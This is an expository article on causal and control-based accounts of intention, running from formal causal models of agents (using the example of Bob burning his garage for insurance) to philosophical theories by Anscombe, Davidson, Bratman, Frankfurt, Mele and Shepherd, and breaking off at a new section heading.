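# Causal and control-based accounts of intention in decision-making agents

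## What does it mean to ask what an agent intended?

An intention is what someone means to do or to bring about. Criminal courts look for intentions to tell murder from accident, and computer scientists have more recently begun to ask about them for machines. They might ask whether a driving program that hit a pedestrian steered towards the pedestrian or merely failed to stop. Causal and control-based accounts of intention, most of them mathematical, are meant to make such questions precise. Under these accounts, what an agent intended depends on what its choice could change and which of those changes gave it a reason to choose as it did. "Agent" here covers anything that picks among options, including a person and, on a generous reading, a driving program or a language model.

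The need to define intention for artificial agents is fairly new. Programmers once built agents with explicit lists of beliefs, desires and intentions. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone can read such an agent's intentions off the code. Programs that learn their behaviour from data contain no such list, and some researchers have responded by avoiding the word "intention". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of lying by language models that left the intention to deceive out of its definition of a lie, on the ground that nobody had clearly defined intention for such models.

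### Plans, intentional actions and the intention with which one acts

One difficulty is that the word "intention" has several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts with three. A writer may intend to finish an article by the end of the month, which is an intention for the future. The writer may type a sentence intentionally, rather than by leaning on the keyboard. The writer may also type it with the further intention of producing an introduction. This third sense, the *intention with which* someone acts, refers to the outcome or outcomes they act to bring about.

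Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) shaped the modern debate, warned against concluding that the word "intention" is simply ambiguous. She thought that the temptation to speak of different senses mostly shows how little we understand the concept. Philosophers still disagree about which of the three explains the others.

Still, in particular cases they can occur separately. Someone can intend to write a book review without having opened the book, so they have a plan but have not yet acted on it. Someone can also drum their fingers intentionally and for no further purpose. The most useful case for what follows is adapted from Anscombe by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A man is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house. He learns that the water is poisoned and goes on pumping. On the Encyclopedia's reading, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither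 intends nor desires their harm. Whether he poisoned them intentionally and whether he pumped in order to poison them are therefore questions that can have different answers.

The formal accounts mostly address the purpose for which an agent acts. Ward and colleagues say they are defining the intention with which an agent acts. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, separate whether the agent meant to perform the action from whether it intended a given outcome in performing it, and they focus mostly on the outcome. Cano Córdoba and colleagues are a partial exception, since they take an intention to be a set of states of the world that the agent plans towards or has committed itself to reach, which is closer to a plan. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that presents the same method at greater length,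 lists Anscombe's three forms of intention and then draws mainly on planning theories. It leaves out the beliefs and states of mind that are central to much of the philosophical debate.

### Bob's garage

Ward and colleagues use an example that can illustrate most of the basic ideas. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. He knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, and it does. Ward and colleagues say he did not intend to destroy the car, and most people would probably agree, though this may not improve their opinion of Bob.

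The insurance payment is Bob's *end* in this example, though he presumably wants the money for something else. Burning down the garage is his *means*. Even if he was sorry to lose the garage, he intended to burn it, because he could not make a claim without a fire. One of Hal Ashton's requirements for a definition of intent suited to algorithms is that anyone who directly intends a result also intends the intermediate results needed to reach it. The loss of the car is a *side effect*, an outcome that Bob knowingly causes but that is no part of his reason for starting the fire.

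None of this absolves Bob of responsibility. Lawyers distinguish direct intent, where a person aims at a result, from oblique intent, where the person foresees the result as almost certain but does not aim at it. In Ashton's example, someone plants a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on the aircraft. The bomber does not need anyone to die to collect the money, but the law can still treat the deaths as murder. Ward and colleagues set out to capture only direct intent, so "Bob did not intend to destroy the car" is a claim about why he acted and does not settle how responsible he is.

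Side effects can also fall on the agent. *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) gives the example of a smoker who gets both pleasure and tar deposits from the same cigarette. The smoker would quit if smoking stopped being pleasant, but not if it stopped leaving tar. Nobody could learn this from a record of what actually happened, because the pleasure and the damage always occur together. The same is true of Bob, whose fire brings both a cheque and a burnt-out car. To tell which outcome he acted for and which he merely put up with, we have to ask what he would have done if the fire had brought only one of them, and this requires a model in which one can occur without the other.

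### The garage as a causal model

The usual tool is a *structural causal model*, a framework developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each variable in the model has an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and from background factors. The model assigns probabilities to the background factors, which are its only source of randomness.

In the garage example, let *D* be whether Bob burns the garage, *I* whether the insurer pays, *C* whether Alice's car burns, and *U* how well things turn out for Bob. Ward and colleagues draw a graph with arrows from *D* to *I*, from *D* to *C*, and from *I* to *U*. No arrow leaves *C*, because whether the car burns does not affect *U*. It helps to add a direct arrow from *D* to *U*, since Bob loses the garage if he burns it.

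Now put in some numbers. Suppose the payment is worth 50 to Bob and the garage 20, and that there is a background factor, the insurer's attitude to suspicious fires, which makes it honour a claim with probability 0.8. The equations are then:

- *I* = 1 if Bob burns the garage and the insurer honours the claim, and 0 otherwise;
- *C* = 1 if Bob burns the garage, and 0 otherwise;
- *U* = 50 × *I*, minus 20 if Bob burns the garage.

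A *setting* is one complete assignment of values to the background factors (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say "context"). This example has only two settings, one in which the insurer honours claims and one in which it refuses. A setting and a choice by Bob together determine the values of all the other variables. We can work these out by starting with the variables that depend on nothing else in the model and following the arrows. This works because the arrows never run in a circle, which nearly all of these accounts require.

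An *intervention* replaces a variable's equation and leaves the others alone. To see what would follow if the insurer paid regardless, we replace the equation for *I* with *I* = 1. This removes the arrow into *I*, and the change affects *U* downstream but not *D* or *C*. Someone who learns that the insurer has paid can infer that there was a fire, and so that Alice has lost her car, but someone who sets *I* to 1 by intervention can infer neither. In the simplest interventions the new equation is a constant, as here, but *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) also allows "soft" interventions, which replace the old rule with a different one.

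So far we have treated *D* like any other variable, but it should be treated differently because Bob chooses it. Everitt and colleagues use *structural causal influence models* (causal influence models for short), which mark some variables as decisions and others as utilities. A decision variable has no equation until the agent supplies one. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to several agents. Choices can still have causes in these models, and *D* may be perfectly predictable to anyone who knows Bob. According to the essay *Agency from a causal perspective*, there only has to be a sense in which the decision could go one way or another.

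The agent supplies a *policy*, a rule that gives its choice for each possible observation. If Bob observes nothing beforehand, he has only two policies, burning the garage and leaving it alone. Burning it brings him 50 − 20 = 30 if the insurer honours the claim and −20 if it refuses. His *expected utility* from burning, the average over settings weighted by their probabilities, is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × (−20) = 20. Leaving the garage alone gives 0, so he burns it.

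Suppose instead that a letter from the insurer tells him in advance whether it will honour a claim. The graph gains a variable for the letter, with an arrow into *D*, and Bob now has four policies:

| Bob's policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Burn whatever the letter says | 20 |
| Burn only if the insurer will pay | 24 |
| Burn only if the insurer will refuse | −4 |
| Never burn | 0 |

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility. Here, that means burning only if the insurer will pay. Once Bob chooses a policy, it becomes the missing equation for *D*, and the causal influence model is again an ordinary structural causal model that supports interventions.

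Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account depends heavily on the assumption that agents maximise expected utility, which they say they use to determine what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. Without that assumption or a substitute, the equations determine what would happen to Bob under each choice, but not which choice he would make.

Some accounts use a different tool, the *Markov decision process*, for choices that unfold over time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action. For a driving program, a state might record the car's position and speed, a pedestrian's position and how slippery the road is. The actions might be to brake, accelerate or coast, and their effects depend on the state, since braking may do nothing on ice. A policy here gives an action for every state. Work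 on machine learning usually adds a reward for the agent to maximise, but Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave it out. The two tools are easy to connect. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (*Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, 2022) draw a one-step Markov decision process as a causal influence diagram, and Everitt and colleagues note that one decision variable can stand for the choice of a whole policy, however many steps it runs for.

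### Bob's beliefs and the facts

What Bob intended depends on his *subjective model*, which represents what he believes, rather than the *objective model*, which represents the world as it is. Suppose his insurance lapsed last month and he has not noticed. Nothing he does can produce a payment, so the objective model has no arrow from *D* to *I*. His subjective model still has that arrow, and he burned the garage for the money. Now suppose instead that Alice had parked behind a hedge where Bob could not see her car. The arrow from *D* to *C* then exists only in the objective model, and he destroyed her car by accident.

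The standard example in the literature comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous about it that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Objectively there is one death, but in Louis's subjective model, as Ward and colleagues draw it, the pedestrian's death and the uncle's are separate variables, and running over the pedestrian has no effect on the uncle. So Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

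Intention therefore seems to depend on the agent's subjective model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define it relative to an "epistemic state", which consists of the agent's utilities and its probabilities over the causal models and settings it thinks possible. For judging blame, however, they would rather use the probabilities the agent ought to have had, because a driver who has had several beers may sincerely think an accident unlikely. When there are several agents, each may also have a model of the others' models. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) formalizes such games, with one correct objective model and a subjective model for each way an agent may envision the game.

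Intention is hard to judge in practice because an outsider usually sees an agent's behaviour but has to guess at its beliefs. *Towards Responsible AI* describes a car whose camera mistakes the 30 on speed signs for 80. The car accelerates to 80 wherever the limit is 30 km/h, so judged by its policy alone, it appears to speed on purpose. Inspecting its internal states would show that it is trying to drive at the limit. Cano Córdoba and colleagues do not model beliefs, and partly for that reason they claim only to find *evidence* of intentional behaviour. Compagno and Zennaro avoid the problem by assuming that the agent knows the true causal graph. This assumption is reasonable for their main example, someone turning on a heater, but they accept that they would have to relax it for more complex systems.

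### Assurance and control

One of two ideas that run through nearly all of this work is that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it some other way would remove the reason to act. Bob's payoffs show how this is meant to work. If the insurer were going to pay him regardless, burning the garage would bring him 50 − 20 = 30 and leaving it would bring him 50, so he would leave it. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed regardless, burning the garage would still bring him 20 and leaving it 0, so he would burn it. He therefore intended the payment but not the loss of the car. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's slightly different rough version, the agent would not have acted if the action had no impact on whether the outcome occurred. Bob also intended the payment by this test, because burning the garage with no hope of a payment only costs him 20.

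The other idea is that intention requires control, so an agent cannot intend what it has no influence over, or at least what it believes it has no influence over. Someone who likes the idea about assurance might want this one too. Suppose Bob needs the money for a debt, and a rich aunt might leave him enough to cover it. If the legacy were certain, he would have no reason to burn down his garage. Taken loosely, the idea about assurance would then imply that he burns it down with the intention of inheriting from his aunt, which is absurd, because nothing he does to the garage affects her will.

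It is harder to say how much control an agent needs to intend an outcome. Someone who buys a lottery ticket has some influence over whether they win, since they cannot win without one. They also would not buy the ticket if they were going to get the jackpot anyway. Yet Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it strange to say that the buyer *intends* to win five million dollars, and would say instead that the buyer *hopes* to win.

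## What makes an action intentional, according to philosophers?

Someone buys a lottery ticket because they want the money and know the ticket gives them a chance of winning it. If they win, most people would hesitate to say that they won intentionally. Most people would readily say that a golfer who sinks a difficult putt did so intentionally, though the golfer also wanted a result and acted to get it. Philosophers disagree about what explains the difference. They also disagree about a more basic question, which is how the things people do on purpose differ from the things that merely happen to them, such as sneezing or slipping on ice. Elizabeth Anscombe looked for the answer in the questions we can ask about an action, Donald Davidson in the action's causes, and Michael Bratman in the agent's plans. Harry Frankfurt and several later writers looked at the agent's control over the action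 as it happens.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social, since it begins with the questions people can ask one another about their actions.

Anscombe saw that the proposal might be circular. If "a reason for acting" just means a reason for which people act intentionally, the proposal explains nothing. An answer that begins with "because" doesn't always give a reason for acting. Someone who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" explains what they did without giving a reason for doing it. So Anscombe identified the right sense of "Why?" by the answers it can receive and the ways people can refuse the question.

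A person can reject Anscombe's question "Why?" by saying "I did not know I was doing that." A man who knows that he is sawing a plank, but not that it is Smith's, can say why he is sawing a plank but not why he is sawing Smith's. The same action can therefore be intentional under one description and not under another. Answering "For no particular reason" does not reject the question, so idle finger-drumming still counts as intentional. But Anscombe thought that if nobody ever had any other answer to give, neither the question nor intentional action would exist.

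People can also refuse the question because the movement was involuntary. Anscombe could not simply exclude involuntary movements, because that notion needs explaining as much as "intentional" does. She instead used the idea of *knowledge without observation*, which we have of many of our own movements. Someone whose leg jerks as they fall asleep knows without looking that it has moved, but does not know in this way what made it move. This distinction let Anscombe pick out such spasms without using the word "intentional".

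She thought that people know their own intentional actions in this way too, which she called *practical knowledge*. Her example is a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record does not match the basket, the record is wrong, but if the man's list does not match it, he has made a mistake in his shopping. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that practical thought relates to action as the shopper's list relates to the basket.

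Agents probably do not always know what they are intentionally doing. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, cites a case from Alfred Mele, who imagines emailing his daughter to make her laugh. When she opens the email and laughs, he does not know it is happening, yet he has made her laugh intentionally. Anscombe considered a similar difficulty, asking how someone who directs a project without seeing it can know what is being done if nobody carries out the orders. Mele can say, without looking, what he is trying to do. That is less than knowing what he is doing, but it may be all that Anscombe's knowledge condition can safely require.

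Anscombe explained purposes with the example of a man who pumps water into a house to poison the people in it. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the household. Anscombe held that these are all descriptions of one action, and that each gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes. She added that nobody can do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that if they do the first, the second will not happen.

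Unlike the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe did not count the hired man at the pump as poisoning the household intentionally, because the answer "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job" does not give a reason for poisoning anyone.

### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

Anscombe denied that carrying out an intention consists in the intention causing the action. In a 1963 paper reprinted as the first chapter of *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson defended the older view that reasons are causes.

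Davidson's central notion is the *primary reason*, which consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and a belief that the action in question is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, moral views and passing urges. Someone can have a pro attitude towards an action without judging it worth doing. Davidson's example is a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it would be a good idea. Bob's primary reason for burning his garage is that he wants the insurance money and believes the fire will get it for him.

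Davidson agreed with Anscombe that reasons apply to actions under descriptions. In his example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not, in the same sense, why he alerted the prowler. Davidson also thought that if we know someone's primary reason for acting, we know an intention with which they acted. If someone turns left at a fork because they want to get to Katmandu, their intention in turning left is to get to Katmandu.

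Davidson argues that an account of intentional action also needs causes, because a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum, in *Action*, give the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut, and he also wants a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus sells. Either desire, with the matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but Larry goes for the haircut. According to Davidson, the haircut is his reason because only that desire, together with its matching belief, causes him to go.

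Davidson's opponents, many of them influenced by Wittgenstein, held that a reason explains an action by making it intelligible. When we learn that a driver raised an arm to signal, we understand the movement as a signal. Davidson accepted this but denied that it excludes causes, since we often redescribe events in terms of their causes, as when we say that an injured person was burned. A related objection was that causes must be logically independent of their effects, whereas the intention to signal is not independent of intentionally signalling. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum reply that nothing counts as sunburn unless the sun caused it, yet the sun and the burn are still separate things.

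Philosophers who reject causal accounts have tried to deal with Larry in other ways. Löhrer and Sehon, whom Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum cite, appeal to what the agent would have done. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which is healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it had it been only healthy, but not had it been only delicious, then she ate it for her health. They hold that these facts reflect her purposes and need not be grounded in causal relations between her mental states and her movements. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues instead that Davidson can explain why one reason prevailed over another only by saying that it was motivationally stronger, and that his opponents can say this too.

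The test for Mary closely resembles the one that showed Bob acted to get the insurance payment, not to destroy Alice's car. A formal account can therefore use such tests without siding with Davidson. It would need a causal model of the effects of Bob's choice, but it would not have to claim that his desires caused that choice.

In 1963, Davidson thought that acting with an intention was the basic notion, and that once he understood it, intending to do something in the future would be easy to explain. But when he later worked on intending, he found it the hardest of the three forms of intention, and he came to think that the other two depend on it.

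### Bratman's plans

Michael Bratman made intending central to his account from the start. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) begins from the fact that people have too little time and reasoning power to work out the best thing to do afresh at every moment. They also need to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves. So they settle some matters in advance and base later decisions on them. For Bratman, an intention is typically part of a partial plan, which the agent fills in over time.

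He held that intentions play several roles that ordinary desires do not. An intention controls conduct, so if nothing changes, the agent will normally at least try to carry it out when the time comes. It also resists reconsideration, so the agent does not reopen the matter without a new reason. Finally, it shapes further reasoning. Someone who intends to see the dentist on Friday has to work out how to get there, and cannot accept a lunch invitation for the same hour without giving up the appointment.

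Bratman uses the example of drinking a milkshake at lunch to distinguish intention from desire. Someone who merely wants the milkshake must still weigh that desire against others, such as a wish to lose weight. If they had instead formed the intention that morning, and nothing unexpected had happened since, they would not normally weigh the pros and cons again. Rationality also requires intentions to be consistent in a way that desires need not be. A person can rationally want to spend Friday afternoon at the dentist and also want to spend it at the beach, but it is irrational to intend both while knowing that they conflict.

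Bratman denied that an intention is a very strong desire combined with a belief that one will act on it. A person may want a milkshake more than anything else on the menu, and even expect to give in, but still be deliberating and so not yet intend to order it. A person may also intend to do something without believing that they will. Bratman imagines intending to stop at a bookshop on the way home, but not quite believing that he will, because he knows that once on his bicycle he tends to go into automatic pilot and ride straight past.

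Bratman's view separates intending from acting intentionally more sharply than Davidson's early work did. In one of his examples, someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that the games are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible, but tries for both because each is hard to hit. The player hits the first target intentionally. If this required an intention to hit the first target, then by symmetry the player also intended to hit the second. The player would then be irrational, since nobody can rationally intend two things they know to be incompatible. But the strategy is sensible, so Bratman concluded that people can do something intentionally without intending to do that very thing, as long as they are carrying out some suitable intention. In an example from Mele that Shepherd quotes, Alice takes each step behind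 her lawnmower intentionally, but we need not suppose that she has an intention for every step.

Some followers of Anscombe deny that an intention for the future is a mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Michael Thompson the view that intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it, however little progress one has made. On this view, someone who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday is already engaged in visiting it. This description is more natural for a trip that needs preparation, such as buying tickets, than for a plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which needs none. It is also less natural for someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has already taken a wrong turn.

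### The climber who lets go

Theories that explain intentional action by its mental causes face a problem, because the right mental states can cause the right behavior in the wrong way. Davidson himself gave the best-known example. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His reason for letting go caused him to let go, but he did not do it intentionally.

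Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Adding Bratman's kind of intention to the example does not obviously help, because we can suppose that the climber has decided to let go in a minute's time and that this decision unnerves him.

In the climber's case, the causal chain goes wrong between the mental state and the movement, so he does not act at all. It can also go wrong after the movement. In another of Davidson's examples, a man tries to shoot someone and misses widely, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man fired the gun intentionally, but it seems wrong to say that he killed his victim intentionally. The case of Louis, who accidentally ran over the uncle he was driving off to murder, is similar. Knowing what an agent wanted and whether it happened is therefore not enough to determine whether the agent brought it about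 intentionally.

Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general what "the right way" is. Other defenders of causal theories have tried, including Mele, who has suggested that an intention must be the *proximate* cause of the action. This rules out cases where an attack of nerves comes between the two. But intentions also produce ordinary movements through nerves and muscles, so the proposal needs an account of where the action begins and which steps are part of it.

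Another common answer is that the movement must be *sensitive* to what the agent intends and to the circumstances. The climber's nervous movement lacked this sensitivity, since his hand would not have adjusted to a stickier rope and would have opened even if he had realised that the rope was still latched to his hips. Yet people can act intentionally without very fine sensitivity. Shepherd discusses a baseball pitcher who tries to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and succeeds, although he would have moved it at exactly the same speed if he had been trying for 69 or 71. Erasmus Mayr goes further with a man who can wiggle his ears but cannot control how they move, so his ability is simply on or off. His movements vary with his intentions no more than those of someone who lacks this ability but intends to wiggle their ears and does so by a fluke.

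### Guidance

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Frankfurt argued that causal theorists were wrong to distinguish actions from other movements by what came before them. He thought the difference depends on whether the person is guiding the movement as it happens. On this view, the climber does not act when his fingers open, because he is not guiding them.

Frankfurt called behaviour *purposive* when its course is subject to adjustments that compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it. For behaviour to count as action, the agent must also guide it. Our pupils widen when the light fades, which is purposive in his sense, but this is not an action because we do not guide it. An agent can guide a movement without constantly intervening. A driver who is satisfied with the speed and direction of a car coasting downhill may never touch the controls, but still guides the car's movement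 because the driver is in a position to intervene.

This makes room for agents much simpler than people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Frankfurt's example of a spider that directly controls its own movements as it walks across a table. Anscombe's and Bratman's ideas fit people better than spiders, which give no reasons and, as far as anyone knows, make no plans. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, regards this as a general weakness of starting from human intentional action, since it makes more elementary forms of agency hard to explain.

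Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, concludes that we should stop trying to rescue causal theories from deviant chains and start from the intuition that control identifies agency. But the pupils remain a difficult case because something in the body regulates them quite precisely. A theory of guidance therefore has to distinguish movements the *agent* guides from those guided only by some mechanism inside the agent. If the answer is that the agent guides whatever it does intentionally, the theory is circular, because guidance was supposed to explain intentional action. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticizes the existing versions of the theory and recommends returning to Anscombe.

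### Luck and skill

Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, in *Intentional Action* (1994), kept the causal approach and tried to write down the missing conditions. Shepherd considers theirs still the most detailed analysis available. Slightly simplified, it counts someone as doing something intentionally if and only if:

- they do it, and their doing it is an action;
- in doing it they follow, and are guided by, a plan that is part of an intention;
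- either it comes about in roughly the way their evidence indicated, or it shows a reliable skill;
- their route to it is a reliable one, and its reliability depends in the right way on their having reliable control over whether they succeed.

The third condition addresses cases like Ann's. She hands out admission slips at a concert hall, blue for men and red for women, taking them from separate pockets without looking. One slip in the blue pocket is really white litmus paper, which turns blue when it touches Harry's hand. Harry ends up with a blue slip, as Ann intended, but through a process unrelated to the one she was relying on.

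The fourth condition excludes success that depends on luck, even when the agent can count on succeeding. In one example, Mike will win $20 if he throws anything but a double six with two fair dice. He throws a seven and wins. His chance of winning was 35 in 36, or about 97 percent (Shepherd puts it close to 92). Mele and Moser deny that he intentionally avoided a double six, because he had no control over how the dice landed.

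Shepherd disagrees, and compares Mike with Nash, a basketball player who makes 92 percent of his free throws. Some of Nash's misses are his own fault, but sometimes he does everything he can and still misses because a normally reliable process misfires. He could no more have intervened to prevent those misses than Mike could have intervened in the dice. Shepherd argues that if nobody thinks this stops Nash's successes from being intentional, it should not stop Mike's.

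Nash and Mike differ in a way that their success rates don't show. Nash would never score if he aimed at the ceiling, while Mike has the same chance of winning however he throws the dice. This suggests that control is the power to make success more or less likely, but an example from Joshua Gert complicates that idea. An agent pushes a button that triggers a device with a 92 percent chance of killing someone. The chance is the same however the agent pushes the button, yet if the victim dies, the killing is clearly intentional. The killer does make death more likely than if he had left the button alone, but Mike also makes winning more likely by throwing the dice, since he cannot win without throwing them. How much control someone has seems to depend on which alternatives we compare their action with, and we intuitively use different alternatives in the two cases.

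### Success again and again

Shepherd's own account starts from the observation that when someone's success looks lucky, we want to know whether they could repeat it. Frankie, a hopeless batter, shuts his eyes, swings as hard as he can, intending to hit a home run, and hits one. His intention caused the result he intended. But if the ball had been an inch higher or a little faster, he would probably have missed.

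For Shepherd, an agent *possesses* control if it can succeed repeatedly and flexibly. To measure this, we hold the agent's plan fixed, vary the circumstances, and count how often its behaviour matches the plan to a given standard. Suppose Bill throws a dart in each of 100 circumstances, always intending to hit the bullseye. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times, and lands within five inches 82 times, so his degrees of control by these three standards are 0.11, 0.46 and 0.82. A different set of circumstances, with a noisy pub or unfamiliar darts, would give different figures. Shepherd does not think we should average them all into a single number, because this would hide what makes Bill better or worse.

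To *exercise* control on a particular occasion, an agent must do about as well as it normally would in similar circumstances. Its plan must also be among the causes of its success, and it must succeed by a causal route that usually leads to success when the agent takes it. This addresses the problem of Davidson's climber, whose nerves make him let go of the rope. If we kept his plan fixed and varied the wind, the weight on the rope and the state of his fingers, an attack of nerves might loosen his grip in 7 of 100 variations, while deliberately opening his hand would release the rope in 99. Because nerves would rarely make him let go, he has not exercised control when they do.

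Whether a success looks like a fluke depends on which circumstances we include. In Shepherd's example, Tormund is both anxious and well rested. His success may look like a fluke compared with other occasions when he is anxious, but normal compared with others when he is rested. Shepherd replies that we have to include everything causally relevant on the actual occasion, both the anxiety and the rest. This works for Tormund but makes the climber's case harder. If we also hold the climber's nervous disposition fixed, panic might loosen his grip nearly every time. Shepherd considers an angel balanced so precariously on a pin that any movement will make it fall. The angel intends to fall, and its intention produces a random twitch that makes it fall. He accepts that the angel's fall is not deviant, because in its situation every route is reliable. It is hard to see why he should not say the same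 of a climber who plans only to be rid of the rope and whose nerves reliably loosen his grip.

### Does control already presuppose intention?

An account that explains intentional action by control needs a definition of control that doesn't rely on intentional action. Shepherd points out how easily such definitions become circular. For example, one natural definition is that people exercise control when their plans cause matching behaviour in a non-deviant way, which is circular if "non-deviant" means "controlled".

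Looking for the mechanism in the brain does not necessarily help. Wayne Wu proposes that an agent has control when an intention directs attention to select one target and one response from the many available, producing an "appropriate" link between them. Shepherd objects that attention can go wrong too, so Wu still has to say what makes the link appropriate.

Shepherd avoids the circle by first defining the possession of control in terms of success rates, then using that definition to say which causal routes are non-deviant. Mele and Moser's first condition takes action for granted, so Shepherd replaces it with "behaviour", which covers anything within an agent's causal reach. Scott Sehon, criticising a similar proposal by Jesús Aguilar, suspects that it reintroduces purposes, because a process can only be reliable *at* something, and we judge this by asking how the agent would have responded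 to its reasons in other circumstances. Shepherd replies that his test holds the agent's plan fixed, so we need not ask what the agent would have done with different aims.

Shepherd's account of control still includes a plan, however. He counts anything as a *plan-state* if it belongs to the agent, represents something as to be done, and helps to bring it about. An intention meets these conditions, and an urge might too. He also notes that engineers and biologists speak of control in systems that have goal-states but no claim to be agents. So control can probably be explained without intention, but it does not seem possible to explain it without a goal, because nothing would then count as repeated success.

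Ernest Sosa imagines an archer whose arrow reaches the target only because a lucky gust of wind corrects its course. He shares the common reaction that the hit is not intentional, and explains it by saying that the hit does not *manifest* the archer's competence. He treats manifestation as a basic relation that we recognise by intuition and cannot define further. Shepherd thinks that intuition misleads us here. In his view, if wind and trees always put this archer's arrows back on course, they are part of how archery works in that place, and the archer hits the target intentionally. Shepherd offers a definition where Sosa does not, but it commits him to a verdict that many people will find strange.

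*Über das Problem des Handelns* (2013) rejects dividing an action into an inward part and an outward part linked by a causal relation. On this view, which descends from Aristotle, the agent's understanding of what they are doing is part of the action and cannot be separated from it. Shepherd replies that a causal theorist need not promise a complete reduction. The theorist can claim that every intentional action involves some causal relation and leave others to explain how anything comes to represent a goal.

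### What each view demands of a formal account

In the earlier example, Bob burned his garage for the insurance. Anscombe would require a formal account to recover the order of his reasons. He strikes the match to burn the garage, and he burns the garage to make a claim. A causal graph alone does not provide this order, because it also has an arrow from the fire to Alice's car, and affecting the car was not one of his reasons. The account has to pick out the effects that Bob could cite in answer to "Why?", under descriptions he knows apply.

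Davidson would require the reason to help cause the action. Suppose Bob also considered the garage an eyesore. A graph in which both the payment and the improved view contribute to his utility would show that he had two reasons for the fire, but not which of them caused him to act. To show that, the account must either represent his attitudes as causes of his choice or instead use a test of what he would have done in different circumstances.

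A model of intention would have to represent commitment to satisfy Bratman. If Bob decides on Monday to burn the garage on Friday, then by Wednesday he may have bought petrol and told a friend that there is no room in it for her piano. A model that recalculates the best action at every moment could predict these actions without representing that Bob had settled the matter on Monday.

To represent guidance, a model must cover what Bob would have done if events had gone differently. Perhaps he would have struck another match if the first had blown out, and moved the petrol if the wind had changed. Or perhaps the thought of what he was about to do made his hand shake, and he dropped a lit cigarette. In both cases the garage burns down because he wanted it to, so the fact that his desire caused the fire doesn't show that he guided it.

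## Can an agent intend what it does not control?

The *control constraint* holds that an agent can intend only what it believes it has control over. It limits what an agent can intend, whereas theories of guidance and skill are about an agent's control over what it is doing. Beddor and Goldstein (2023), in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, give the example of Jason, who is watching the Jaguars play football on television and is certain that nothing he does will affect the result. He can want the Jaguars to win, but he cannot intend it.

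### Why nobody intends everything that follows

Logicians often represent attitudes using *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could be. To represent Ana's intentions, we take all the worlds in which she does everything she intends. On the simplest theory, she intends whatever is true in all of them. Suppose she intends to ski at both Zermatt and Chamonix this winter. She skis at Chamonix in all of these worlds, so the theory correctly implies that she intends to ski there. More generally, the theory implies that an agent that intends something also intends everything it entails, a property logicians call *closure under entailment*.

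The same property causes a problem when the police intend to arrest whoever committed a murder. They can do this only if a murder took place, so the theory implies that they intend the murder to have taken place.

It is also hard to count means as intended without counting side effects too. Carol intends to get drunk and believes that she must buy alcohol first. It would be irrational for her not to intend to buy any, but getting drunk does not logically entail buying alcohol, since someone might give her a bottle. We can fix this by considering only worlds that fit Carol's beliefs, because she buys alcohol in all of those in which she gets drunk. But she also has a hangover in all of them, so the theory now implies that she intends the hangover. It also implies that Bob, who burned his garage for the insurance, intended to destroy Alice's car, and even that anyone who believes that the Western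 Roman Empire fell in 476 intends it to have fallen then.

Some failures of closure are due to ignorance. William III could intend to avoid war with France without intending to avoid nuclear war, because he had no concept of nuclear weapons. *Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025) gives the example of someone who intends to keep to a vegan diet without intending to avoid cysteine, because they do not know that it comes from animals. But Carol knows that she will have a hangover, and the police know that there was a murder, so a logic of intention needs another way to exclude these consequences.

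### Intentions as answers to a question

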